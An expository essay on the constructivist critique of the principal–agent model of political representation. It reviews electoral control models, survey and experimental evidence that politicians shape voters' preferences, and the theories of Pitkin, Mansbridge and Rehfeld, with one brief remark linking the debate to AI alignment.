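# The constructivist turn against the principal–agent model of political representation

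## The standard picture: voters as principals, representatives as agents (1963–1999)

Political representation means speaking, deciding or acting in politics on behalf of others. Members of parliament represent districts, union leaders represent workers, and a campaigner may speak for people who never chose a spokesman. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, political scientists described electoral representation in roughly one way. In this account, voters choose someone to do what they want done, then keep or remove that person according to the results.

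From about 2006, a loose group of theorists known as constructivists, including Michael Saward and Lisa Disch, rejected the first step of that story. They hold that representing people helps shape what those people want, what they see as their interests, and which group they think they belong to. If so, a senator whose votes match constituents' wishes may have helped produce those wishes, so the match is poor evidence that the senator serves anyone well. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, described a problem this creates for researchers, who expect politicians to respond to people's preferences but keep finding that those preferences depend on context. Disch attributed the problem to the researchers' expectation rather than to any failing of the public. The dispute matters for AI because much work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems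 do what the people they serve intend, or what is good for those people) treats a user or the public as having fixed wants for the system to satisfy.

### Terms, and three assumptions

Much of the vocabulary comes from economics. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, gives the usual definition of accountability. One person, the *agent*, is accountable to another person or group, the *principal*, if both understand that the agent must act in some way on the principal's behalf, and if the principal has some power to reward or punish the agent's performance. Employees are agents of their employers, chief executives are agents of their boards, and on this account elected politicians are agents of their electorates. A *constituency* is the set of people whom a representative counts as representing, whether or not they live in one electoral district.

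"What the principal wants" can mean several things. A *preference* is a ranking, as when a commuter prefers cheaper petrol to better buses. The same commuter has an *interest* in clean air, even if they have never thought about it, and may hold the *opinion* that governments should stay out of how people travel. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose scheme appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, ties interests to whatever determines people's life prospects, such as material resources, and opinions to their values, principles and priorities. Brian Barry linked interests more closely to preferences, holding that a policy is in your interest if it gives you more opportunity to get what you want. Others insist that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Scholars of representation never agreed on a measurable definition of interests,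 and the encyclopedia gives this as one reason political scientists set interests aside and studied expressed preferences.

Preferences are *fixed* (economists say exogenous) when nothing inside a model changes them. They are *shaped* (endogenous) when the process that is supposed to serve them also forms or changes them. An economist who fixes preferences can accept that people change their minds, but assumes that the causes lie outside the thing under study. This is harmless in a study of bread prices, but it is a much bigger assumption in a study of politicians, because trying to change minds is a large part of their work.

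In this report, the standard picture consists of three assumptions. The *priority assumption* is that what the represented want exists before representation and does not depend on it. The *authority assumption* is that the represented authorize their representative and can hold them to account. The *match assumption* is that representation is good to the degree that what is done matches what the represented want.

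Authority and match can occur separately. A colonial governor might happen to do exactly what the inhabitants want without any authority from them, and an elected fraud has authority but delivers nothing. Match, however, depends on priority, the assumption that voters' preferences exist before representatives act on them. A tailor who cuts a suit to fit the customer has done something useful, while one who persuades the customer that the suit fits has perhaps done something else, though the customer leaves satisfied in both cases. Saward and Disch challenge priority, which leads them to doubt match. Andrew Rehfeld, whom readers often group with them, challenges authority and leaves preferences fixed.

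The standard picture also includes an older debate about whether a representative should be a *delegate*, who follows constituents' expressed wishes, or a *trustee*, who follows their own judgment about what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate position most strongly with James Madison, who thought that representatives responsive to a large and varied population would offer some protection against faction. Edmund Burke defended the trustee position, telling the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Rehfeld later argued that the distinction conflates three separate questions. Disch draws the contrast more starkly in a 2022 Democracy Paradox interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*: "If we control them, they are delegates. They're not representatives."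 For two centuries, the debate was about how much weight a representative should give to voters' wishes, so neither side needed a theory of where those wishes came from.

### Miller and Stokes measure the match

In *Constituency Influence in Congress*, the political scientists Miller and Stokes (1963) made the match assumption measurable. They complained that much of the evidence that districts controlled their congressmen was indirect. Members broke with their parties and felt pressure from home, but neither fact shows that constituents controlled them. So immediately after the 1958 congressional election, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the sitting member, any opponent, and a sample of constituents in each of 116 districts.

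The sample of constituents was small, with fewer than 2,000 people in all, or about 17 per district. Miller and Stokes checked it by comparing the Democratic vote their respondents reported in each district with the official returns, and found a correlation of 0.93. They warned that this figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because districts differ far more in party vote than in most other things.

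A second difficulty was that most voters knew nothing about the bills before Congress, so Miller and Stokes compared members and voters on three broad dimensions instead. These were social welfare (including public housing, aid to education and full employment), American involvement abroad (such as foreign aid and sending troops), and federal action for the civil rights of Black Americans. On each dimension they ranked members by their recorded votes and again by what they said in confidential interviews, and ranked districts by their constituents' average view. A correlation of 1 would mean that the districts furthest to one side always had the members furthest to that side, and a correlation of 0 would mean that a district's position did not help predict its member's.

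| Issue | District opinion and the member's votes | District opinion and the member's perception of it | District opinion and the member's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | about 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Foreign involvement | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Civil rights | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Miller and Stokes found moderate agreement between districts and their members on welfare, none on foreign affairs and fairly strong agreement on civil rights. They then asked whether the agreement came from constituency control, which could work by two routes. A district might elect someone who already shares its views, so that the member does what the district wants by following their own convictions. Or the member might form a picture of what the district wants and follow it in order to win again. On civil rights, even under the assumption least favourable to the second route, that route explained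 more than twice as much of the variation in votes as the routes through the member's own views. On welfare, the route through the member's own views explained twice as much as the route through perceptions of the district.

Control also requires voters to take the candidates' positions into account, and there was little evidence that they did. In contested districts, fewer than one in five constituents had read or heard anything about both candidates, and well over half said they had read or heard nothing about either. What voters did "know" was mostly of the kind "he's a good man", and only about 3 percent of their comments touched on any legislative issue. About 84 percent of the vote came from party loyalists voting for their own party.

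Yet more than four-fifths of the members who had faced an opponent thought that their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. Miller and Stokes thought the members overestimated how visible they were, since the people who write letters and attend meetings are not typical, but did not think them entirely wrong. Members win at the margin, so even a small group of voters who notice their record can matter. Parties, newspapers and interest groups also pass on simplified signals about a member, which voters may absorb without learning what the issue was. And the threat of defeat can influence members even if voters never carry it out. In 1958, Representative Brooks Hays of Arkansas, who had acted as go-between in the Little Rock school crisis, lost his seat to a write-in candidate because voters thought him too moderate on civil rights. The sample included only thirteen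 voters from his district, but all of them had read or heard something about both men.

The article concluded that no single tradition of representation fits American practice. Civil rights came closest to the delegate model. Welfare looked more like a contest between national parties, in which each side could roughly infer the other's views from the party label. Foreign policy somewhat resembled Burke's model, except that members tended to defer to the President's judgment instead of using their own.

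The diagram of influence on which the analysis rests matters most for the later argument. Arrows run from the constituency's attitude to the member's own attitude and to the member's perception of the constituency's attitude, and from both of these to the member's vote. Another pair of arrows connects the member's attitude and perception, but no arrow points to the constituency's attitude. Miller and Stokes considered that members might agree with their constituents because someone who grew up in a place will probably share its values, whether or not the voters care. They did not consider that members might have changed their constituents' attitudes, which could also produce a correlation of 0.57. This is a minor omission in a study of 1958, when so few voters could name a position their member held, because an unknown member probably doesn't persuade many people personally. But the parties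 and newspapers that carried the signals may have influenced voters' attitudes.

Later researchers asked the same question with better measurements. Page, Shapiro and colleagues (1984), in *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress*, used a 1978 election survey that, unlike the 1958 survey, sampled by congressional district. This gave them better, though still imperfect, estimates of district opinion. They found a high degree of representation on social welfare and, to their surprise, on women's issues. Representation was nearly as high on race, but much lower on abortion and on law and order.

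### Pitkin's account, and the dispute over it

Hanna Pitkin published *The Concept of Representation* in 1967, four years after the Michigan study, and it is still the usual starting point for theorists. Pitkin examined how people use the word "represent" and sorted the uses into four views. The formalistic view concerns how someone gained the position and whether anyone can remove them from it. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the represented, and on the symbolic view, a representative stands for them much as a flag stands for a country. The substantive view concerns what a representative does for people. Pitkin's own definition, which belongs to this last view, is that representing means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to ...".

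Each half of the definition limits the other. A representative who served people's interests but ignored what they said would be a guardian, and one who did only what they said would have nothing to contribute. Pitkin therefore thought the delegate and trustee views were both partly right. The represented must somehow be present in what the representative does, but the representative must be the one acting. When the two disagree, something has gone wrong, though the representative may not be at fault. Pitkin ruled out only serious conflict that persists.

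Pitkin's definition requires less agreement between representatives and constituents than Miller and Stokes's correlational test does. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that a representative need not act in response to the principal's wishes, but that those wishes "must be potentially there and potentially relevant". *Hanna Pitkin's "Concept of Representation" Revisited* calls this conditional element potentiality and describes it as a relatively neglected part of her account. On that essay's reading, citizens are represented only if they feel that someone would defend their interests if they were threatened. A survey of current opinion does not measure this, since constituents with no opinion on an obscure tariff can still have a representative who would hear from them if the tariff began to harm them.

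Scholars disagree about whether Pitkin held the principal–agent model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin understands representation primarily as a principal–agent relationship, in which the represented authorize the representative and use sanctions to hold the representative to account, and Pitkin's influence partly explains why later scholars paid so much attention to electoral procedures. Disch reads Pitkin's book as a bold departure from the one-to-one model, in which a single representative answers to a single constituency, and thinks that many of Pitkin's successors went less far. Disch finds in Pitkin the idea that representatives mobilize constituencies by claiming interests in their name. Saward charges Pitkin with taking the represented as given.

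Pitkin's text does not treat the three assumptions alike. On authority, the encyclopedia's reading looks too strong, even on its own evidence. Pitkin does write of a "principal", but also complained that the formalistic theorist sets no standards for how a representative should behave, and dismissed the accountability view as a minor strand in the literature. Someone who thought authorization and sanctions were central to representation would hardly say this. On match, Pitkin does not require representatives to agree with voters' wishes, only to serve their interests without giving them well-founded grounds to object. This standard is weaker and harder to measure.

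Pitkin's text supports both readings on whether people's wishes must exist before they are represented. If wishes need only be potentially there, they may not have formed yet, and the representative may help to form them, as Disch argues. But Pitkin also requires that the represented be capable of action and judgment of their own, and that they not object to what the representative does in their name. Such an objection would seem to count for little if the representative had supplied the standard behind it. Pitkin therefore needs the represented to have some standpoint of their own, but does not say how much of it they must have beforehand.

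### Elections as a way of controlling agents

Economists were meanwhile working on the authority assumption and did not question priority. They asked how far the threat of losing office could make a selfish politician do what voters want.

In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) begins by assuming that all citizens have the same income, the same tax bill and the same tastes for private goods and a single public good, so they agree on the ideal amount of public spending, G*. The politician shares those tastes but also gains extra income from public spending, because the government overpays contractors, who return some of the overpayment as campaign contributions, business for the politician's law firm, or promises of future jobs or lecture fees. An unchecked politician will therefore spend more than G*.

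Voters respond by setting a ceiling on spending and removing anyone who goes over it. Suppose that an unchecked politician can make M in side income in a term, and that a politician who respects the ceiling can still make P. Let s be the official salary, w the pay in an ordinary job, and d the discount factor, meaning the value now of one unit of income a term from now. A politician with one further term in prospect respects the ceiling when

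M − P < d(M + s − w).

The left side is what the politician gives up this term by showing restraint. The right side is what the politician would lose by being out of office next term, discounted because it comes later. Voters can lower the ceiling until the two sides are nearly equal, or until spending reaches G* if that happens first. A higher salary gives voters more control because the politician has more to lose, while longer terms reduce their control because the punishment is further away. Voters have no control in a final term, though Barro suggests that parties may help by offering appointments to former officeholders who showed restraint.

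In a simpler case, office is worth 10 a term to a politician, a lobby offers a favour worth 4, and the discount factor is 0.8, so 10 next term is worth 8 today. Voters dislike what the lobby wants in return and remove anyone who takes the favour. A politician who always refuses it gets 10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. One who takes it gets 10 + 4 = 14 and is then removed, with nothing further to come. The politician therefore refuses, and the lobby would have to offer more than 40 to change that decision. If voters re-elected everyone regardless, taking the favour every term would be worth 14/0.2 = 70, so the politician refuses only because of the threat of removal.

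Would the voters go through with it? In this example they would, because all politicians are alike. The challenger values office and the lobby's favour exactly as the incumbent does and faces the same threat, so the challenger will behave exactly as the incumbent should have. Voters lose nothing by carrying out the threat. (They gain nothing from it directly either, so the threat is credible but only just.)

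Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, builds a fuller model on the same foundation and calls the officeholder "an agent of the electors". Campaign promises play no part in it, because nothing binds a politician to keep them. Voters instead ask a question Ferejohn borrows from a Kansas farmer, "But what have you done for me lately?" Ferejohn also assumes that elections continue indefinitely, with no known final term. If everyone knew which term was a politician's last, voters would not re-elect anyone into that term. The term before it would then become the last, and by the same reasoning voters would lose control over every earlier term.

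The voters' difficulty in this model is that they see results and not conduct. The officeholder observes how favourable conditions are, a random quantity θ, and then chooses an effort a, which is costly. The voter gets

u = a × θ

and cannot tell a lazy politician in good times from a hard-working one in bad times. The best available rule is a cutoff: re-elect if u reaches some level K, and otherwise remove. If K is too high the officeholder gives up and enjoys the office while it lasts, and if K is too low the officeholder coasts. In Ferejohn's simplest case, with θ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and effort costing its own amount, the officeholder tries to meet the standard only when θ is at least one half, and so loses office about half the time through no worse fault than bad luck. Voters do better when office is more valuable. They do worse in a two-party system, where a defeated party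 can expect to return when its rival stumbles and so has less to fear from losing.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in Ferejohn's solution. Voters get more out of a politician if their standards grow more lenient over time, rather than staying the same from term to term as Ferejohn held, because the prospect of easier terms later rewards hard work now. The correction changes the best rule but not the voter's objective.

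Disagreement among voters is a much more serious problem for the model. Ferejohn considers voters who each care only about their own share of what the government produces and announce the share that would win their vote. The incumbent needs only a majority and satisfies the one that asks for the least. Anyone left out would have done better to ask for a little less, so the voters undercut one another until they all ask for nothing, and the incumbent provides nothing. Voters regain control if they all agree to judge the government by total output and ignore their own share. The principal in an electoral control model therefore has to be one person or a group that has agreed to act like one. Ferejohn notes that how voters would settle on a common standard is an open question. A constructivist might well answer that a large part of what politicians do is get a scattered public to see itself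 as having a common standard.

Both models also assume that all politicians are equally good. Reed (1994), in *A Retrospective Voting Model With Heterogeneous Politicians*, dropped that assumption and found that voters then have two problems. They have to get decent work out of whoever holds office (moral hazard) and keep bad politicians out of office (adverse selection). Doing better on one usually means doing worse on the other. Fearon describes the same contrast as one between sanctioning poor performance and selecting good types.

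The numerical example shows why selection and sanctioning can conflict. Suppose the incumbent who took the lobby's favour is also much more able than any challenger. Voters who look ahead will want to keep that incumbent anyway. Knowing this, the incumbent takes the favour. The threat of removal worked only because voters lost nothing by carrying it out. Fearon's two functions correspond closely to the two routes that Miller and Stokes described in 1963. Selecting a good type means electing someone whose own convictions already match the district's views, while sanctioning works on a politician who studies the district's opinion for fear of losing the seat.

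All of these models fix voters' wants at the start. Barro gives every citizen the same utility function, which determines G* before any politician appears. Ferejohn defines voters' utility as u = a × θ, so they prefer more output whatever the officeholder does. In the example, the voters' dislike of what the lobby is after is fixed in the same way. Selection models also take wants as given, since a "good type" is good by the standard of what voters already want, and Fearon accordingly describes acting on the principal's behalf as doing "what the principal would want". Barro was open about the simplification, which he made to separate the problem of control from the problem of disagreement. Ferejohn remarks that candidates will try to persuade groups of voters to abandon the common standard and vote for their own share, though that would change how people vote, not what they want. Politicians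 in these models choose how much to spend, how hard to work or whether to take a favour, but they can't persuade voters that the favour was a good idea. The models therefore can't be used to distinguish a politician who met the voters' standard from one who talked them into a lower one.

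## Evidence that politicians shape what voters want (1964–2017)

The importance of this gap in the models depends on how firmly voters hold their preferences and whether politicians can change them. By the time Barro and Ferejohn were writing, survey researchers already had reason to doubt that voters' preferences were firm. Evidence that politicians change those preferences came more slowly, because when a voter and a politician agree, researchers can't tell from a single survey who held the view first.

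### Answers that change between interviews

Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. (Miller and Stokes took their measure of district opinion from the 1958 round.) *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared each person's answers across the rounds. Party loyalty was stable, with a correlation above 0.7 from one interview to the next, but the correlations for policy questions ran from about 0.3 to 0.5. About thirteen people in twenty took the same side of an issue in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

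The pattern over time suggested that people were not simply changing their minds. If opinions drift, a person's 1956 answer should predict their 1958 answer better than their 1960 one, because opinions have had less time to change. A correlation of 0.5 over two years would fall to roughly 0.25 over four, but the four-year correlations were almost as high as the two-year ones. On one question, whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers were almost exactly what one would expect if a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and made one up to oblige the interviewer. If 30 percent of people never change their answer and 70 percent choose between two answers at random, then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 of them, or thirteen in twenty, will repeat their answer.

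This is a problem for the priority assumption, since a representative can't match a preference that nobody has. But *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that used the same interviews, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes, because a person's answers can vary around a real attitude. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions. If these critics are right, voters do have preferences but surveys measure them badly. That would save the priority assumption but make correlations like those of Miller and Stokes harder to interpret.

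John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold a set of considerations, meaning reasons that might tip them one way or the other, rather than a settled opinion or none at all. Many of these considerations conflict, and people get them largely from what politicians, officials, journalists and experts say. In his account, people take in a message if they are paying enough attention, and they accept it unless they know enough to notice that it clashes with their values or their party. When an interviewer asks for their opinion, they average whichever considerations come to mind first, which depends on the week's news and even on the previous question. Zaller drew on a 1987 pilot survey in which interviewers asked people to describe what was on their minds as they answered, then repeated the questions about a month later. Many people mentioned reasons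 on both sides.

Zaller's account can explain Converse's numbers even if nobody answers at random. Suppose everyone has three considerations on one side of an issue for every one on the other, and answers from the first that comes to mind. The chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, or about twelve and a half people in twenty. So we can't tell from instability alone which of the two accounts is right.

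Politicians can change the opinions people report without making them give up any belief. Suppose someone has three reasons to support a policy and one to oppose it, and answers an interviewer by drawing on one of those reasons at random. If this person hears and accepts two more reasons to oppose the policy, the chance that they say they support it falls from 75 percent to 50 percent. Zaller found large-scale patterns of this kind in opinion on the Vietnam War, where the people who heard most from political leaders held views most like theirs. In 1964, when most American leaders backed the war, liberals who followed politics closely supported it more than liberals who did not. As the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against the war and attentive conservatives went on supporting it.

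Zaller did not consider all such influence sinister. He kept the term "elite domination" for cases in which leaders bring people to hold opinions they would not hold if they had the best available information. (Whether the remaining cases are only learning, with deeper preferences left as they were, is a question for the defenders of the standard picture.)

### The same choice in different words

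Experiments give stronger evidence about causes than survey patterns do. In the best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72 percent preferred a programme under which "200 people will be saved" to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, "400 people will die", and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme. Because the programmes were identical in the two versions, a politician who chooses the wording could find majority support for either.

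Politicians seldom choose between exact equivalents like these. More often they stress one feature of an issue and leave out another. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that 85 percent of respondents would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began "Given the importance of free speech", and 45 percent when it began "Given the risk of violence". This difference isn't irrational, since free speech and violence are both worth considering before answering. Zaller's account predicts it if the opening words bring one consideration to mind ahead of the other. But the difference makes it hard for a researcher to say which figure a representative ought to match.

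Both of these experiments gave people one frame at a time, but voters often hear two opposing ones. When Sniderman and Theriault presented opposing frames together, people tended to choose the side that fitted their existing principles. James Druckman ran a broader test in 2004 using disease-type problems. Some participants read one version of a problem and then a restatement in the opposite terms. Others discussed it in small groups, where either everyone had read the same version or half had read each version. The restatement and the mixed groups greatly weakened the framing effects and often removed them. Discussion among people who had all read the same version weakened them less. The effects were also weaker among participants with more expertise.

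Druckman's result partly supports the priority assumption. If people fall back on their principles as soon as they hear both sides, those principles presumably existed beforehand. But the result holds only where someone offers a competing frame or where voters talk to people who heard the issue framed differently, which depends on parties, newspapers and the voters' own friends. Voters will usually hear an opposing frame in a presidential race, but they may not hear one about a state pension bill.

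### Polls as a guide to wording

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that, contrary to what many Americans thought, politicians more often used polls on major issues to promote a policy than to choose it. Politicians would first choose the policy, for reasons such as their own convictions or the demands of party activists and donors, and then use polls and focus groups to find the words that would make it popular, a practice Jacobs and Shapiro called "crafted talk". Their main cases were President Clinton's attempt to reform health insurance in 1993 and 1994, and the programme of the Republican majority that took control of the House of Representatives in 1995. In the White House, polling influenced the presentation of the health plan, such as its emphasis on security for people who already had insurance, much more than its contents.

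Here, politicians used polls to learn which arguments would work on voters. Someone who measured only how often politicians consulted public opinion would count this as responsiveness.

The health plan also shows that crafted talk can fail. About three in five Americans favoured it when Clinton presented it in September 1993, but only about two in five did by the following summer, after insurers and Republicans had countered with their own messages. Such failures seem to be common. George Edwards found in *On Deaf Ears* (2003) that presidents' efforts to move public opinion usually failed. Ronald Reagan, whom admirers called the Great Communicator, never won majority support for aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and public support for more defence spending fell while he was in office.

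### Which came first, the politician or the policy?

Suppose a voter supports a candidate and then learns that the candidate disagrees with them about pensions. The voter can switch to a candidate who shares their view or change their mind about pensions. Either way, a survey on election day will show that the voter agrees with the candidate they support. To tell which happened, a researcher needs to know what the voter thought about pensions before learning the first candidate's position.

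Gabriel Lenz's *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009) used surveys that had interviewed the same people repeatedly to re-examine four cases that earlier researchers had attributed to priming, in which voters give an issue more weight in judging candidates after a campaign makes it prominent. It found little sign of priming. Publicity about an issue taught some people where the parties or candidates stood, and those people then often adopted the position of the one they already preferred. *Follow the Leader?* (Lenz 2012) extended the approach to several countries and to upheavals such as wars, disasters and economic booms and busts. Even when an issue became highly prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them about it. They more often adopted the policy views of a politician they had already chosen.

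Lenz found that voters do judge politicians on performance, as they do in Ferejohn's model, so the book does not show that elections fail to control politicians. But Ferejohn's voters know what they want and reward whoever provides it. If voters take their policy views from the incumbent, they have to judge performance on matters where the incumbent can't sway them as easily, such as the state of the economy.

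Repeated interviews also often can't show why voters adopt a politician's position. When Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford debated unemployment policy in 1976, viewers tended to adopt their favourite's position. They might have deferred to the candidate, or they might have heard a good argument that appealed to values they already held. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, point out that both explanations predict the same survey results, because politicians usually state a position and argue for it together.

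To separate them, Broockman and Butler persuaded eight Democratic members of a Midwestern state legislature to randomize which letters they sent to constituents. For each legislator, pilot surveys identified the four positions likely to be least popular in the district. Callers then asked registered voters for their views on those four issues, and the researchers dropped the few who agreed with the legislator on all four. Letters that took a position did so only on issues where the recipient had disagreed or had no opinion. The letters went out on official stationery from the state capitol. About a week after they arrived, callers asked the recipients for their views again in what looked like an unrelated survey.

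The first trial, in the summer of 2013, involved one legislator and 1,146 voters. Half the voters were assigned to receive a letter with policy positions and short arguments, and half got nothing. The callers later reached 395 of the 1,146. In spring 2014 seven other legislators wrote to their constituents on seventeen issues, from the minimum wage and marijuana to driving licences for undocumented immigrants. This time everyone got a letter, in one of three versions. The first described only the legislator's background, services and local achievements, the second added a position with almost no justification, and the third argued for the position at length. On a proposed state pension scheme, for example, the legislator wrote in the brief version that the scheme would benefit many residents and their families. In the long version, the legislator discussed the success of the existing fund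 for public employees and how few Americans had any retirement savings.

If voters judge politicians by their positions, they should have kept their own views and thought less of the legislator. If they respond to arguments, the long letter should have done better than the brief one at both changing their views and preserving their opinion of the legislator. If they defer to the legislator, the brief letter should have worked as well as the long one.

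| Letter | Compared with | Shift in opinion towards the legislator | Change in approval among voters who had disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, position with short arguments | no letter | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| 2014, position barely justified | letter without positions | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| 2014, position argued at length | letter without positions | 0.022 | 0.016 |

Both outcomes are on scales from 0 to 1. For opinion, 0 means opposing the legislator's position, 0.5 means being undecided and 1 means agreeing. Only the shifts of 0.063 and 0.039 are clearly different from zero. In 2013 the letter made people about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator. In 2014 the long argument did no better than the bare announcement, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The legislators did not lose approval, even among people who had opposed the policy. The 2014 results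 rule out a drop in approval much larger than 0.03.

These shifts are small, but the 2014 letters taught few recipients the legislator's position. They raised the share who could correctly identify it by only 11 to 14 percentage points. If the brief letter moved only those who learned the position from it, they moved by about 0.039/0.108, or roughly a third of the scale. The same calculation for the long letter gives about a sixth, which suggests how rough the estimate is.

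The result for approval may be the more surprising of the two, since the threat to withdraw support is what keeps politicians honest in Barro's and Ferejohn's models. It needs some caution, though, because only a fifth of the 2014 control group had heard of their legislator, and a single disagreement by post is very different from an election in which an opponent repeats it every day. The follow-up calls reached between a third and two-fifths of the original respondents, who were somewhat older than the rest and, in 2014, more opinionated. Broockman and Butler expect that voters would react differently on moral questions or matters personally important to them. They also do not call the deference blind, because a constituent may reasonably suppose that a legislator knows more about pension funds than they do. They conclude that democracy can work in reverse, by "distributing politicians'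 policy judgments to citizens".

### What persuasion does to the numerical example

In the previous section's example, office is worth 10 a term, the lobby's favour is worth 4 and the discount factor is 0.8. A politician earns 50 by always refusing the favour and 14 by taking it against the voters' wishes.

The politician could instead spend 3 a term on advertising, polling and speeches to persuade voters to want what the lobby wants. The politician then takes the favour, the voters approve of the policy, and nobody has a reason to remove the politician. Each term is worth 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 and the whole career is worth 11/0.2 = 55, which is more than compliance is worth. A researcher who compares policy with opinion will find a perfect match whether the politician complies with voters or persuades them.

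Persuasion makes the voters' protection much weaker. The politician now keeps the job either way, so the lobby only has to cover the cost of 3, whereas before it had to offer more than 40. Barro's remedy, a higher salary, makes no difference here, because if office were worth 100 a term, the politician would be choosing between 100 and 101.

Edwards's findings about presidents make it unrealistic to assume that persuasion always works, so suppose it works with probability *q* each term. A politician who pays for the campaign and takes the favour without checking the result earns 11/(1 − 0.8*q*). This exceeds 50 only if *q* is above 0.975, a success rate that hardly any real politician could count on. But a politician who polls the voters after the campaign, and refuses the favour if they remain unconvinced, never loses office. Each term is then worth 7 + 4*q* on average, which is more than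 10 whenever *q* is above 0.75. If advance testing can reveal whether a message will work before the politician pays for it, the politician spends the 3 only in terms when it will succeed, and gains even if those terms are rare. (These calculations treat polling as free.) Jacobs and Shapiro described this use of polling, and it makes a long record of failed persuasion less reassuring than it looks. Policy matches opinion in every term, because the careful politician does what voters already wanted when persuasion fails and takes the favour only when it succeeds.

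The example does not show that the voters are worse off. They might have misunderstood a good policy, in which case the politician helped them by changing their minds, while also benefiting from it. Agreement between policy and opinion is not enough to determine whether voters are worse off, and Disch later used findings of this kind as the starting point for another standard of good representation.

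### Mansbridge: four forms, and a wider agency model

In 2003, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge tried to update theory to match what researchers were finding about American legislators. She distinguished four forms of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. In the *promissory* form, voters judge representatives by whether they keep their campaign promises. In the *anticipatory* form, representatives try to do what voters will approve of at the next election, regardless of what they promised at the last one. In the *gyroscopic* form, representatives follow their own principles and common sense, and voters choose them because those principles seem sound. In the *surrogate* form, representatives speak for people outside their districts, as when a gay member of Congress represents gay people across the country.

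Anticipatory representation is hard to reconcile with the priority assumption, because the preferences that count are the ones voters will have in two or four years, and these do not exist yet. A representative who cares about them has as much reason to influence them as to predict them, and the politician in the example spends 3 a term on persuasion to influence them. Mansbridge saw this problem and held that the quality of communication between elections matters, in particular whether the representative educates voters or manipulates them. Judging this means looking beyond a single representative and district, to whether opponents, parties and the press give voters a fair chance to think the matter over. Druckman's finding about competing frames partly supports that standard.

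According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three newer forms do not rely on formal authorization and accountability, so they should not count as principal–agent relations. This conclusion seems hasty for anticipatory representation, since the incumbent in Ferejohn's agency model also looks ahead to the next election and is not bound by past promises.

Mansbridge's later work also stayed within the agency model. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2009) returns to Fearon's contrast between sanctioning and selection, and argues against relying on sanctions alone. Under the selection model, principals look for an agent who already has "self-motivated, exogenous reasons for doing what the principal wants", and then largely leave that person alone. In the working paper that preceded the article, Mansbridge (2008) recommends selection where an agent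 is hard to monitor, faces unforeseeable decisions and needs to act flexibly, as is true of most legislators. Mansbridge thought political scientists had neglected this route to constituency control since the 1970s, although the data suggested that it predicted behaviour better in many circumstances. In practice the two models are always mixed, with selection at the core and sanctions at the edge.

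Under the selection model, representatives are still accountable, but through giving reasons. A representative may explain a decision, as the Supreme Court does in its opinions. Or representative and constituents may question each other to find out whether they still agree and whether their grounds for agreeing have changed. Mansbridge calls this second kind deliberative accountability, and it at least allows for preferences that change. Changing preferences play little part in the rest of the model. Mansbridge's definition treats the agent's motives as exogenous and keeps "what the principal wants" as the standard for choosing the agent. If voters pick a like-minded representative and then, as Lenz found, adopt that representative's position on each new issue, they will go on agreeing with their choice for years and have less and less reason to ask which of them changed their views.

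## Rehfeld: representation without democratic authority (2006–2011)

The evidence on persuasion concerns voters who choose their representatives, but Andrew Rehfeld, a political theorist then at Washington University in St. Louis, began with people who had no such choice. In *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006), he considers Libya's delegate to the World Trade Organization. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969 and had banned political parties. No Libyan voter had chosen the delegate or could remove them. Yet everyone at the organization knew who represented Libya, and a popular exile who came to Geneva to claim the job would not have got into the meeting.

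This case contradicts the authority assumption. The diplomats agreed about who represented Libya just as they agreed about who represented Norway, and a theory of representation ought to explain what they were agreeing about. Replying that the Libyan delegate was not really a representative, and that diplomats use the word loosely, does not explain this. A Libyan can also say "that man represents my country, and he has no right to" without contradicting himself, which would be impossible if only legitimate representatives were representatives.

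David Plotke raised a related worry in 1997. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the emphasis on competitive elections could be ideologically motivated, since during the Cold War it gave Western theorists grounds for saying that the Soviet Union had no real representation.

### An audience and its rules

Rehfeld took his solution from the philosophy of law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that people in a legal system know which rules are laws because its officials share a further rule for identifying them, the *rule of recognition*. In Britain, this rule is roughly that whatever the monarch and Parliament enact together is law. A cruel statute is still a law if Parliament passed it in the proper way, and its opponents can say so while campaigning to repeal it.

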